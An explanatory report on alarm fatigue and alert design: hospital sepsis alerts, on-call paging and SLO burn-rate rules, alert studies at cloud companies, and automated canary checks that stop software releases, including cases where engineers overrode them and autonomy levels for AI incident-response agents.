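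The threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Michigan would have missed many more patients if it had copied Emory's setting. A study of the model's first version at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that it did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more patients with several illnesses. A high base rate helps precision, but it may also mean patients are harder to tell apart.

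Two features of the 2026 test may make the new version look better than it is. Wong and colleagues left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores for them. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases. Their definition of sepsis also required a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert could prompt the orders that later counted as evidence it was right. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version went live, which suggests this effect was small.

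TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes an analysis of 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, in which the sepsis model's average area under the curve was 65%. Epic responded that most of those studies tested first-generation models and pointed to the 2026 results. That is a fair defence of the new sepsis model, but in August 2025 more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one, compared with 95 using its replacement.

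### Randomised trials

Accuracy studies can't show whether an alert helps patients. In one randomised trial of Epic's first version, staff treating 285 emergency patients with sepsis saw the model's warning, and a pharmacist was automatically notified. Another 313 patients received standard care. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, the alerts cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. The median number of days patients spent alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1. A model that ranked patients poorly at Michigan could evidently still speed up treatment when a pharmacist was also notified, though the trial can't separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's.

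Other trials found smaller effects. A machine-learning alert in a Thai hospital shortened the median time to antibiotics from 50 minutes to 46. Scott and colleagues introduced alerts for septic shock, the most dangerous stage of sepsis, in a random order across sites. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* reports that their main measure of early treatment was 39.0% in one group and 38.9% in the other, and that the alerts had no material effect on the time to antibiotics.

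The most favourable recent result comes from a non-randomised study. *Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* found that after one health system began showing Epic's scores to clinicians, 1.21% of all inpatients died, a third fewer than the 1.82% that a statistical model predicted without the scores. But only about one in three patients who die in American hospitals has sepsis. If that held here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death to explain the whole drop, so other changes probably account for much of it.

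The SCREEN trial, published in 2025, was large enough to look for an effect on deaths. It tested a simple rule, not an AI model, on 60,055 ward patients in five Saudi hospitals. The rule sent an alert when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. At first the software calculated alerts on every ward without showing them to staff. Wards then began to display the alerts, and the order in which wards made the switch was random. Nurses acknowledged 73% of the alerts on wards that displayed them.

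About 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see alerts and 3.1% when they couldn't. But after adjustment for differences between wards and time periods, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. The adjustment matters because more wards had visible alerts later in the trial, when more patients had COVID-19. Critical Care Reviews warns that the benefit depends heavily on how the statistical model accounts for those changes.

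Patients on wards with visible alerts also had more emergency calls for resuscitation, started kidney dialysis more often and had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics. The pandemic may explain some of these differences too. But alerts that lead to more treatment can harm patients who didn't need it, and a hospital that counts only missed cases of sepsis won't detect that harm.

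## How do on-call engineers keep alerts worth answering?

Software engineers write most of their own alerts, and often the systems those alerts monitor, whereas nurses work with monitors that other people designed. Engineers can therefore rewrite an alert, delete it or fix the fault that keeps setting it off.

On-call engineers have to be ready for problems throughout a shift, often at night or over a weekend. Urgent alerts arrive as pages, which interrupt the engineer immediately. Google's *On-Call* allows five minutes to respond to a network failure that is costing revenue, so the engineer has to stay within reach of a laptop. It allows 30 minutes for a stuck batch of customer orders. Failing backups for a service that hasn't launched yet only create a ticket, a task for working hours.

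Google aims for no more than two incidents in a 12-hour shift, so engineers have time to find and fix the cause of each one. In one of its examples, handling a page properly takes four hours, so two would fill most of a working day. One reader told Google that engineers at their company got about a hundred pages in 24 hours and ignored many of them.

### What deserves a page

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* sets four conditions for a page: the problem must be urgent, the engineer must be able to act on it, the response must need human judgement, and the problem should be new. If the response is always the same, such as restarting a program, engineers should automate it. Google links these rules to fatigue, since an engineer can react with urgency only "a few times a day" before tiring.

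Most pages should also report a symptom that users notice, not a possible cause. SoundCloud's *Alerting on SLOs like Pros* points out that a site with hundreds of servers nearly always has one or two down, and its software can work around them. Paging for each dead server would wake someone for a problem that no listener had noticed. At the retailer, a page should go out when customers aren't receiving their refunds. A slow payments database is a possible cause, which engineers can check on a dashboard once they know refunds are failing.

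Google tests new alerts before they can page anyone. For about a week, the alert might only email the person who wrote it. The team then uses the number of emails to predict how many pages the alert would add and decides whether to accept it.

The limit of two incidents comes from Google's experience, not from an experiment, and fewer pages may not make engineers happier. Barteneva (2020), in *Study on Human Factors and Team Culture to Improve Pager Fatigue*, found no correlation at Microsoft between the number of pages and engineers' satisfaction with on-call work. Having the power to improve it mattered more to them. Barteneva studied about 200 engineers in teams of 10 to 20, so there were few teams, and a satisfied engineer doesn't necessarily respond faster. But the result is a good reason to let the people who receive alerts change them.

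### An idea from intensive care

Some engineers learned about alarm fatigue from hospitals. Jalleda, then a director at Yahoo, opened the 2017 talk *Want to Solve Over-Monitoring and Alert Fatigue?* with the familiar figure that 72% to 99% of heart-monitor alarms are "false or clinically insignificant", and presented the top of that range as a "99% false alarm rate". Jalleda also cited a patient's death in 2010 after nurses missed alarms.

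The remedy in the talk came from Zynga, a games company where Jalleda had worked. In 2013 its systems produced more than 100,000 alerts a month, and about 40 reliability engineers supported more than 25 game studios. The engineers colour-coded alerts by priority until they ran out of colours. Jalleda then gave each team an alert budget. A team that exceeded it temporarily lost the reliability engineers' support and had to handle its own alerts.

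Jalleda reports that false alarms fell by 90%, engineers began responding within five minutes, and downtime fell to about a tenth of its previous level. This is a manager's account of their own project, and Zynga also grouped related alerts, automated some repairs and put developers on call, so we can't tell how much the budgets contributed. Still, the budgets corrected a problem with incentives, because studios had been able to add as many alerts as they liked while those alerts woke another team.

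### Error budgets and burn rates

An alert budget limits the number of alerts, but engineers still need a way to choose which ones to keep. Google's method starts from a service-level objective (SLO), such as 99.9% of requests succeeding over 30 days. The other 0.1% is the error budget, so a service that gets a million requests in that time can fail 1,000 of them and still meet its target.

The burn rate measures how fast the service is using up this budget:

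burn rate = current error rate / error rate allowed by the SLO

At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days. At 10, it lasts three days. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes. Since 30 days contain 720 hours, the share of the budget used in h hours is the burn rate × h / 720.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs* uses this arithmetic to show what is wrong with simpler rules. The most obvious rule sends an alert whenever the error rate over the past 10 minutes reaches 0.1%, even though 10 minutes at that rate uses only about 0.02% of the monthly budget. If the error rate stayed at exactly 0.1%, the rule could send an alert every 10 minutes, or 144 a day, and the service would still meet its target for the month.

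Averaging over 36 hours makes the alerts more precise, because an alert then means the service has used 5% of its budget. A total outage still triggers an alert quickly, because it pushes the 36-hour average above 0.1% in just over two minutes. But the outage stays in the average for a day and a half, so the alert continues long after engineers have fixed the problem. Google calls this delay the reset time. While the old alert is still active, engineers could easily miss a new failure.

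Another common rule sends an alert only after the error rate has stayed too high for a fixed time. If that time is an hour, a total outage uses 140% of the month's error budget before the alert goes off. The timer also restarts whenever the error rate briefly returns to normal. In Google's example, the rule waits for 10 minutes of continuous errors, but the service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. Each failure uses nearly 12% of the budget, so the budget is gone in under an hour and a half without an alert.

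Some hospital remedies used the same kind of delay. Delays suit alarms for brief disturbances that correct themselves, but repeated short failures can add up to serious harm, and an alarm whose timer restarts with each failure will miss them all.

Google's preferred method sends a page when the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over both the past hour and the past five minutes. An hour at that rate uses 2% of the monthly budget, so the one-hour window ensures that the problem is large enough to matter. The five-minute window confirms that it is still happening.

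Suppose 15% of requests fail for 10 minutes. The five-minute average passes the limit of 1.44% almost immediately, and the one-hour average passes it after five to six minutes, when the page goes out. The five-minute average falls below the limit about five minutes after the errors stop, which ends the alert. If the alert used only the one-hour average, it would continue for about an hour.

A single limit of 14.4 would miss slower problems. A burn rate just under it would use up the whole budget in about two days without triggering an alert. Google recommends starting with four pairs of windows, with tickets for problems that can wait until morning.

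| Response | Burn rate | Long window | Short window | Budget used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page | 14.4 | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 2% |
| Page | 6 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 5% |
| Ticket | 3 | 1 day | 2 hours | 10% |
| Ticket | 1 | 3 days | 6 hours | 10% |

SoundCloud uses the same numbers but adds a delay before each alert fires, two minutes for the fastest page. When a service has just started receiving traffic, a few early errors can dominate the average over every window and set off all four alerts. Google generally advises against such delays but accepts very short ones for this kind of noise.

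The numbers in the table are meant for services that rarely fail, so they don't suit most AI agents. The retailer's agent fails in 5% of conversations, so its SLO might be 94% success. The burn rate would then reach 14.4 only if 86% of conversations were failing. If a bad version doubled the failure rate to 10%, the burn rate would be only 1.7. No page would go out, and the slowest alert would open a ticket after about 14 hours. Google mentions a more extreme case. If a service has a 90% target, even a total outage uses only 1.4% of the budget in an hour, so the one-hour page can never go off.

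The retailer would have to page its engineers at much lower burn rates. It should also keep using canary releases to compare new versions with old ones.

### Agents with few tasks

Strict targets cause the opposite problem for a service with little traffic. Google's example receives 10 requests an hour and has a 99.9% target. It handles 7,200 requests in 30 days, so the target allows seven failures, and each one uses 13.9% of the error budget. Google gives the burn rate from a single failure as 1,000, which is right for the five-minute window, where the failed request is probably the only one. Over the hour, one failure in 10 requests is a burn rate of 100. Both rates are far above the alert threshold of 14.4, so every failed request pages an engineer.

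Even a fairly busy agent can be in this position, because its most serious errors may involve only a few of its tasks. Suppose the retailer's agent for business customers pays 10 refunds a day and the retailer wants 99.9% of them to be correct. The error budget for a month is then 0.3 of a wrong refund, so a single mistake is more than three times the budget. Google accepts that a company may want to investigate every failure when requests are rare and valuable, but notes that an alert comes too late in that case. The retailer would do better to check each refund before the agent pays it.

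For failures that matter less individually, Google suggests several remedies, each with a drawback.

Engineers can generate artificial traffic, for example with a program that simulates a customer request every few seconds. This provides more data, but the program can imitate only some of the requests customers make. Its successes can also hide real failures. If 990 artificial requests an hour succeed while all 10 real ones fail, the error rate is 1% and the burn rate is 10, too low for the fastest page. The six-hour page would go out only after more than three and a half hours. Counting real and artificial requests separately would avoid this, but there would again be too few real requests to measure the error rate reliably.

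Engineers can also monitor several small services as one, though this can hide a failure in one of them. The retailer's business agent has 200 conversations a day and its main agent has 20,000. If the retailer monitored them together, a complete failure of the business agent would raise the combined failure rate only from 5.0% to 5.9%. Google recommends combining services that are likely to fail together, such as those that share a database. Two agents that use the same model and payments system might qualify.

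A third option is to make each failure less harmful by having the software retry automatically or save the request for later. This works well when an agent is looking up a delivery date. Retrying a refund is riskier, because the first attempt may have gone through even though the agent received an error.

The simplest change is to lower the target. At 99%, the service with 10 requests an hour is allowed 72 failures a month. One failure in an hour is a burn rate of 10, which doesn't trigger a page, but two failures would. The company has to decide whether customers would be content with 99%, since the target also affects other decisions, such as when to stop releasing new features.

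### Alerts at large cloud companies

Many companies are far from following these rules. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems*, examined more than four million alerts that Huawei Cloud's systems produced over two years, and surveyed 18 of its on-call engineers. They looked for design faults among the alerts that took longest to handle and in periods with the most alerts, and found six:

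- vague names, such as "Instance x is abnormal"
- the wrong severity level
- rules that are unsuitable or out of date, often because they monitor hardware whose failure no longer affects customers
- alerts that soon clear by themselves or keep switching on and off
- alerts that repeat for hours
- cascades, in which one failure sets off alerts in every service that depends on it

Repeats and cascades cause alert storms, which the study defines as more than 100 alerts from one region in an hour. One storm lasted from 7 a.m. until noon and produced 2,751 alerts from 200 rules. A single rule, a warning at the lowest severity level, produced about 30% of the alerts. Storms happened weekly or even daily, and 17 of the 18 engineers said they were very tiring. Fourteen of the 18, including everyone with more than three years' experience, said the written instructions for each alert were of only limited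 help.

Yang and colleagues didn't estimate how many alerts needed action. Such estimates depend on the stage at which researchers count alerts, just as the hospital figures depend on which alarms researchers include. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) counted raw alerts at an internet company they call Company-X. More than 70% of its 200-odd systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure. Many came from limits that were too sensitive or from routine events, such as a nightly restart.

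Microsoft engineers log problems that need investigation as incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that 11.0% of the incidents detected by monitors in Microsoft's generative AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% in other services. Even real incidents don't always need a quick response. *How Incidental are the Incidents?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of 18 other Microsoft services, found many incidents that engineers chose not to prioritise once they knew the cause.

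For the AI services, missed failures were a bigger problem than false alarms. Customers or engineers reported 38.3% of incidents before any monitor did, compared with 13.7% for other services. Users often had to report poor answers themselves because the service didn't return an error. The data end in February 2024, when nearly half of these services were still in development or preview, so monitoring has probably improved since. But a team with a new agent may need to add alerts for bad output while removing noisy ones.

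Company-X reduced its alerts by filtering out those that are nearly always on, since these give engineers little information. The filter finds them by adding an imaginary alert every minute and looking for real alerts that keep occurring alongside it. In tests on four systems, the filter removed 94–96% of alerts. Two older methods, which grouped or suppressed similar alerts, removed 87–91% and lost some critical alerts.

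On one of the company's gaming platforms, the filter cut alerts from 300,000 a day to 15,000. That is still about 10 a minute, so a language model then decides whether anyone needs to act, groups the important alerts and suggests a cause and a remedy. The average time to recover from a failure fell from 156 minutes to 21. This is a before-and-after comparison on one platform, and the suggested remedies could have shortened repairs even if the number of alerts hadn't changed. The filter also can't distinguish a real fault that is always present from noise, which matters for agents.

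Yu and colleagues also used language models to propose 1,174 changes to the alert rules, and engineers accepted 32% of them. They accepted 81% of proposals to remove duplicate rules, but 25% of those to change a limit and 11% of those to vary a rule by time of day. Removing duplicates seems a good place for any team to start, because it loses no information. *Intelligent Monitoring Framework for Cloud Services* (2024), a study of monitors in 791 Microsoft services, also lists redundant monitors as a cause of noisy alerts.

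### Muted and overlooked alerts

Muting alerts can help if engineers use the quiet time to make repairs. The team that ran Bigtable, a Google storage system, once received so many emails and pages about slow requests that it often missed problems that affected users. It switched off the emails, temporarily loosened its performance target and worked on the underlying faults. Google says this helped the team improve the service sooner.

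Muting an alert is riskier when nobody plans to unmute it. Huawei's engineers considered rules that block alerts effective, but they wrote them by hand and had no clear way to decide when a rule was out of date. A software update can make a harmless alert important, and the old rule will still block it. A retailer that changes its agent twice a week should therefore give every mute an end date and review it after each release.

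Engineers can also miss an alert because its priority is too low. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2020) report in *Automatically and Adaptively Identifying Severe Alerts for Online Service Systems* that engineers receive far more alerts than they can investigate and concentrate on the highest level. An outage of 911, the American emergency number, shows the danger. In April 2014, a coding error at a call-routing facility in Colorado left more than 11 million people in seven states without the service for up to six hours. According to APCO, an association of emergency-communications staff, more than 6,600 calls never reached a call centre.

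*April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, examines a failure of emergency calls in several states. According to IEEE Spectrum, the monitoring software had classed the problem as "low level". Staff at Intrado, which routed the calls, were already dealing with alarms from a separate outage in Oregon and didn't realise how serious this one was. The low classification also stopped the system from automatically rerouting calls to another centre in Miami. Intrado's staff learned of the outage only when the telephone company CenturyLink rang them. The FCC concluded that basic safeguards would have prevented the outage, and the two companies agreed to pay fines totalling $17.4 million. Overload and the wrong severity level both contributed, but nothing in these accounts suggests that staff distrusted the alarm.

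Two years earlier, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital had set off 97 automated emails before the stock market opened, and nobody acted on them. The law firm WilmerHale explains that the emails weren't designed as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight's system sent out more than four million orders while trying to fill 212, and according to the SEC, the American financial regulator, the firm eventually lost more than $460 million. The loss is a warning to any team that reduces its pages by turning them into emails, though fatigue can't explain it.

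Distrust of noisy signals played a clearer part in a three-hour outage that a manager describes in Microsoft's *Listen to your service*. The team regularly checked measurements for early signs of trouble, but some were so noisy that engineers could easily dismiss a warning as noise. One measured how long the system took to look up a user's groups. This should have taken milliseconds, but the average had regularly been jumping to nearly 10 seconds. On the day of the outage it reached about 30 seconds, and users could no longer log in. An alert set at one second would have correctly warned the team repeatedly before then.

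## What happens when an alarm can stop a software release by itself?

In October 2016, Google began rolling out a faulty configuration change to the load balancers that direct web traffic to its cloud customers' servers. The change went to a single site first, and the canary there set off a warning. According to Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine Incident #16020* (2016), the warning was "not sufficiently precise" for the on-call engineer to halt the rollout immediately. Errors rose from 2% to 45% of requests, and the incident lasted more than two hours.

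An automatic stop would have halted the rollout without waiting for an engineer to believe the warning. But a stop based on imprecise warnings would also halt many healthy releases, and the engineers who wrote those releases would look for a way around it. They can usually override the stop, retry the release or delete the check that failed.

### How Google judges a canary

By 2018, Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. Davidovič and Beyer explain how it works:

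1. A rollout tool, the program that installs the change, applies it to the canary group. Some or all of the rest of the service is the control group.
2. The tool sends CAS a list of what is in each group and the period to compare. CAS needs at least five minutes of data.
3. CAS runs a set of checks. Each check takes one measurement, such as the crash rate, and applies a statistical test to decide whether the canary group passes or fails in comparison with the control group.
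4. CAS predicts the result of each check from similar releases in the past, and ignores any failure that it predicted.
5. If any other check fails, CAS returns a single verdict of "fail" for the whole release. The rollout tool then rolls the change back, pauses it or alerts an engineer.

The developers deliberately left out a confidence score. With a score, each rollout tool would have needed its own rule for how much confidence justifies a rollback. A single verdict keeps that decision in one place, but it also prevents rollout tools from treating a borderline failure differently from a disaster.

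The fourth step exists because many measurements fluctuate even when nothing is wrong. For each statistical test, CAS calculates how often past releases have passed, giving more weight to recent releases and to those in similar conditions. If that rate isn't above the test's minimum pass rate, CAS predicts that the test will fail and ignores it. Suppose a strict test has a minimum pass rate of 90% and fails any release whose error rate is more than 1% above the control group's. If a service's error rate often varies by 3%, the test will soon fail so many releases that CAS ignores it. A looser test, which allows a 10% difference, has a lower minimum, so it must fail many more releases before CAS ignores it.

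This spares engineers from tuning tests by hand and removes a common kind of nonactionable alarm. When a measurement has no history, CAS first tries to build one by running the check on past releases. If it can't, it starts with its most lenient setting. A new service may therefore have the least protection in its first weeks, when its developers know least about how it fails.

### Retries and mistrust

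Engineers sometimes change a program's behavior on purpose. CAS fails the new version the first time, so its developers designed it to adapt when an engineer tries again. But an engineer may also retry a faulty version, assuming CAS was wrong to fail it. CAS can't distinguish the two cases, and Davidovič and Beyer warn that after enough retries, it will treat a dangerous anomaly as normal and stop flagging it.

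CAS might start ignoring a real fault after only a few retries. Suppose a service's last 10 releases all passed the strict test, and an engineer then keeps retrying a faulty version. CAS flags the first attempt. The past pass rate is then 10 out of 11, or 91%, still above the 90% minimum, so CAS flags the second attempt too. By the third attempt the rate is 10 out of 12, or 83%, and CAS ignores the failure. If the looser test had a minimum of 50%, CAS would ignore the same fault from the eleventh attempt. This example counts every release equally. In the real system, retries should count for more because they are recent and very similar to each other, so CAS could adapt sooner.

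Retrying is risky even if the system learns nothing. The retailer's trigger catches 80% of bad versions. If an engineer tried a bad version three times on different customers, and the results were independent, it would have a 49% chance of passing at least once. A version with an obvious fault would fail every time, so the extra risk comes mainly from versions with faults near the limit.

Davidovič and Beyer expect fewer blind retries as CAS improves, because engineers will be more likely to investigate a failure than to dismiss it as a false alarm. If so, the danger is greatest while the system still raises many false alarms. A team could reduce it by requiring engineers to record what they found before they retry, and by counting repeated attempts at the same version only once.

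Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which engineers pushed a release despite a failed canary, and the release turned out to be broken. They attribute many of these cases to mistrust of complex automation, though they don't give a number. In response, the developers added graphs and explanations that require no knowledge of statistics.

Engineers also had some reason to mistrust CAS. In one example, a new version takes twice as long to handle each request but does a much better job. CAS uses each location's history separately, so it flags the slower responses again in every new location, and the engineer has to deal with each false alarm. An AI agent updated to reason for longer before it answers could cause the same problem.

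Google's developers found it hard to measure whether CAS was worthwhile. They believe it has prevented hundreds of serious outages, and groups at Google that don't use it have noticeably more of them, though those groups may differ in other ways. The developers considered an experiment that would let some failed releases through, but outages vary so much in severity that they didn't expect a clear answer. Instead, they read reports of large outages and looked for ones that CAS could have prevented but didn't. This method can't find healthy releases that CAS stopped, so Davidovič and Beyer have no estimate of how many there were.

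### Finding the release at fault

A fault that appears after a release may have another cause, such as failing hardware or a different release. This is a serious problem for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which had more than 300 releases on a typical day in 2018. About 45% of its clusters, or groups of servers, received several releases on the same day. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system Microsoft built to decide which release, if any, to stop.

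Gandalf forecasts how often each kind of fault should occur, based on the past 30 days. If the actual number is more than four standard deviations from the forecast, it looks for a release to explain the difference.

It starts with timing. When the fault occurs on a machine, Gandalf counts one vote against every component that the machine had received an update for beforehand. If the fault came first and the update later, Gandalf counts a veto, because an update can't cause a fault that began before it. For each component, it adds up the votes (P) in four time windows: one hour after the update, 24 hours, 72 hours, and the whole period since. It also adds up the vetoes (B) from the 72 hours before the update. The score for a component is

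sum over the four windows of weight × log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

The weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a fault that soon follows an update counts the most.

Suppose a fault occurs on 40 machines within an hour of an update. If it had occurred on only 2 machines before the update, the fraction is 39/3, or 13, and the score is high. If it had occurred on 30, the fraction is 11/31, or about 0.35, and its logarithm is negative, which counts in the update's favour.

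Gandalf next rules out any update that had reached fewer than 80% of the machines with the fault. Of the updates that remain, it selects the one with the highest timing score. A separate model, trained on past releases that engineers had reviewed, then determines whether the fault affects enough machines and customers to justify stopping the release.

Location mattered far more than the veto. Li and colleagues found that adding the location test raised precision by 77%, while removing the veto lowered it by only 8.7%. When Microsoft updates several components within a few hours, the updates have similar timing but usually go to different machines. Gandalf also lowers an update's score as the weeks pass, since a fault that returns probably has a newer cause. Without this adjustment, precision fell by 58.8%.

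The method finds the release that triggered a fault, which isn't always the one that caused it. In one example, a faulty update deleted an important folder, with no immediate effect. When a later update to another component tried to use the folder, Gandalf attributed the resulting faults to the later update.

The retailer has a simpler problem. Its canary and control groups use the same payments system on the same day, so a fault in that system would raise failures in both groups and mostly cancel out when the two are compared. The retailer would need something like Gandalf only if it released several changes to the same customers at once.

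### Gandalf's accuracy

Li and colleagues report results for two classes of release: software on the machines that host customers' programs, and services that manage those machines and handle customers' requests.

| | Software on host machines | Management services |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 155 | 37 |
| False alarms | About 13 | 2 |
| Missed failures | No high-impact outages | 2 |
| Precision | 92.4% | 94.9% |
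| Reported recall | 100% | 99.8% |

For the host machines, the 155 critical failures and the precision that Li and colleagues report imply about 13 false alarms. The 100% recall means only that no bad release caused a high-impact outage, so Gandalf could have missed any number of smaller faults.

For the management services, Gandalf filed 39 incidents, of which 2 were false, and missed 2 real issues. By the usual definition, its recall is 37 out of 39, or about 95%, not the 99.8% that Li and colleagues report. They may have calculated the share of approved releases that were healthy. Gandalf approved about 1,160 releases in this class, and all but 2 were healthy, which is 99.8%. That share is always high when bad releases are rare. Only about 39 of the 1,200 releases were bad, so a system that approved every release would have scored about 97%.

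Gandalf's precision is still impressive. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of healthy versions, while the retailer's trigger wrongly flags 10%. If about 3% of versions were faulty, that higher rate would give the retailer's trigger a precision of about 21%.

The system succeeded partly because developers could weight each kind of fault from 0 to 100 according to how much it mattered. They might give 0.01 to timeouts, which often happen for no important reason, and 10 to an error that nearly always means a bug in the code. When Li and colleagues reset the weights for newly discovered faults to the default, recall fell by 73.2% and precision by 1.8%. Setting the weights took little work, as developers adjusted only 18 kinds of fault over about six months.

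Teams also wanted different balances between precision and recall. Those with few engineers wanted only true alarms, because they had little time to investigate. Those that ran critical services insisted on catching everything. In early 2018, Microsoft had to update millions of machines quickly to fix Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in computer processors. It set Gandalf for very high recall and had enough engineers available to check every alarm. The retailer might likewise accept more false alarms for a version that changes how its agent pays refunds than for one that only changes its greeting.

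### Overriding a correct stop

Engineers still overrode Gandalf despite its good precision. Li and colleagues describe a case in which Microsoft was updating the service that handles requests for computing resources. Gandalf stopped the update in the canary regions because faults had appeared in another component. The team responsible for the update replied that, in its experience, such faults were unrelated to its service, and the release manager asked to bypass the stop. The update went on to the pilot regions, where the same faults appeared and Gandalf stopped it again. This time the team investigated more thoroughly and found that its update was the cause. Customers in the pilot regions reported problems, but by then a fix was in place, and the faulty update never reached the main production regions.

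The team had a plausible reason for the override, since a fault in another component often has a cause other than the update. The second stop was more convincing because it came from different regions. If the team had retried the update in the same regions, another problem there could have caused both failures.

Li and colleagues report that experienced engineers were often sceptical of Gandalf at first, but that many later insisted on investigating every stop. Some teams made it a rule not to continue a release until Gandalf approved. Li and colleagues attribute the change to Gandalf catching complex failures that experts had missed and showing its evidence. With each stop, engineers could see a ranked list of faults, where they occurred, how they compared with the period before the release, and how many customers they affected. Microsoft later also described sceptics becoming advocates.

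Both accounts come from Gandalf's developers, who don't report how often engineers overrode it before and after. Engineers had another reason to like Gandalf, which cut the time for a full release by more than half. Before it, release managers had to exchange many emails with other teams to clear up suspicious alarms. Still, the claim about evidence fits the chemical plant experiments, where being able to check alarms had a similar effect.

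People can also bypass a stop without doubting it. Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that delivers customers' websites and applications around the world. In October 2025, its protection system correctly blocked some faulty configuration data. Engineers then tried to clean up the stuck data by hand, which bypassed the block. The data spread and caused an outage, mainly in Europe and Africa (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, *Azure Front Door*, 2025).

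Twenty days later, the service had a worse outage, which was not caused by an override. Another faulty configuration passed every health check because it caused a crash only after the checks had finished. The rollout appeared to have succeeded, so the system saved the configuration as its "last known good" version. An automatic rollback would therefore have restored the faulty configuration.

Microsoft responded by closing the bypass, so even maintenance work must now go through the same stages and health checks as any other change. Microsoft also slowed configuration changes so that they took about 45 minutes to spread instead of 5–10, and planned to speed them up again once more safeguards were in place.

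Flagsmith, a smaller company whose software lets developers switch features on and off, drew the opposite lesson a few months later. Its *When Canary Alerts Go Wrong* describes how the company released a faulty version in January 2026 and then tried to release a fix. In two regions, the alarms were still active because of the faulty version's errors, so the release system rejected the fix. Engineers spent about three hours working around the rejection by hand. The next day, the company added an option to skip the canary in an emergency.

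Unlike Microsoft, which closed a bypass that had overridden a correct stop, Flagsmith added a bypass because a release had been stopped wrongly. About two weeks later, Flagsmith fixed the underlying error by making its alarms count only failures of the version being released, which should reduce the need for the bypass. But the first release under the new alarms was rolled back because two functions that process large batches took more than a second, which is normal for them.

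A bypass is much easier to justify for a fix than for a new feature, because delaying a fix leaves customers on a version known to be bad, while a new feature can usually wait for someone to investigate. Cloudflare, which delivers websites, revised its emergency "break glass" procedures after global outages in November and December 2025.

### Checking the checks

Meta runs automatic health checks on thousands of internal services, and every change to its code or configuration must pass them. A failed check usually rolls the change back. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these checks were noisy. Some had limits so tight that ordinary variation exceeded them, some ran on groups of machines that were too small, and some failed because of faults in services the team didn't control.

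This led to a form of alarm fatigue, even though the system acted without waiting for anyone to respond. Engineers stopped investigating a check's failures when most of them were false. The owners of noisy checks soon downgraded them or went through the paperwork to have them deleted, so the checks no longer protected the service.

Meta's remedy was to measure how well each check performs. Every day, software compares the checks' results with what happened afterwards, including how engineers classified each alarm and whether they retried the same change after a rollback. It uses this comparison to estimate each check's precision and recall, which the check's owner can see in a catalogue. Before changing a check, its owner can run the new version on 30 days of past data to see how many real failures it would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

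Meta's false positive rate fell from 12.1% to 2.7% over one year. KL and colleagues don't define this rate, but two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures to confirm it. That suggests the rate is the share of failed checks that were false alarms, which would mean precision rose from about 88% to 97%. If it were instead the share of healthy changes that failed, Meta would have been stopping about one healthy change in eight at the start of that year.

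The drop would be less impressive if the checks also became worse at finding faults. KL and colleagues warn that a check too loose to fail catches nothing. But they give no company-wide figure for recall, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from looser limits.

Retries are also imperfect evidence of false rollbacks. If an engineer retries the same change after a rollback and it goes through, the rollback was usually false. But as the CAS example showed, an engineer can also retry a bad version until it passes, and the software might then count a correct stop as a false alarm. Owners who relied on that count would loosen a check that had worked. Retries are still useful to a team that would otherwise have no record of its false rollbacks, as long as someone reviews a sample of them.

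Comparing past verdicts also can't show that a measurement now measures something different. *Backstitch* (2026) describes a rollback in June 2026, after a new version's response time appeared to rise by about 300%. The release included an updated measuring tool that had begun counting its own regular calls as customer requests.

According to KL and colleagues, most owners never changed a new service's default check, so improving the defaults helped more than improving any single team's checks. Similarly, one bad default limit on the patient monitors in San Francisco could set off thousands of alarms. Documentation, a chat channel and regular office hours also brought more checks up to an acceptable standard than several quarters of work on dashboards did.

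### AI agents that carry out the response

CAS, Gandalf and Meta's checks determine whether a release may continue. Google now also uses AI agents to investigate failures in live services and choose a response, such as a rollback. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues (Google, May 2026), sets out five levels of autonomy for this work.

| Level | What software does | What people do |
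|---|---|---|
| 0 | Monitors the service | Investigate, decide and act |
| 1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Decide and act |
| 2 | Also proposes a response and carries it out | Approve each response first |
| 3 | Decides and acts alone in well-defined situations | Handle unfamiliar problems |
| 4 | Manages whole incidents, including several attempts at a fix | Set the limits and step in if necessary |

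By this standard, the retailer's trigger already works at level 3 because it withdraws a version without human approval, even though it only compares two percentages. *AI in SRE*, a shorter companion post by Malesevic and Heiser, points out that a process that ordinary software already handles well doesn't need an AI agent. The retailer might leave the trigger as it is and use an agent to investigate why a version failed.

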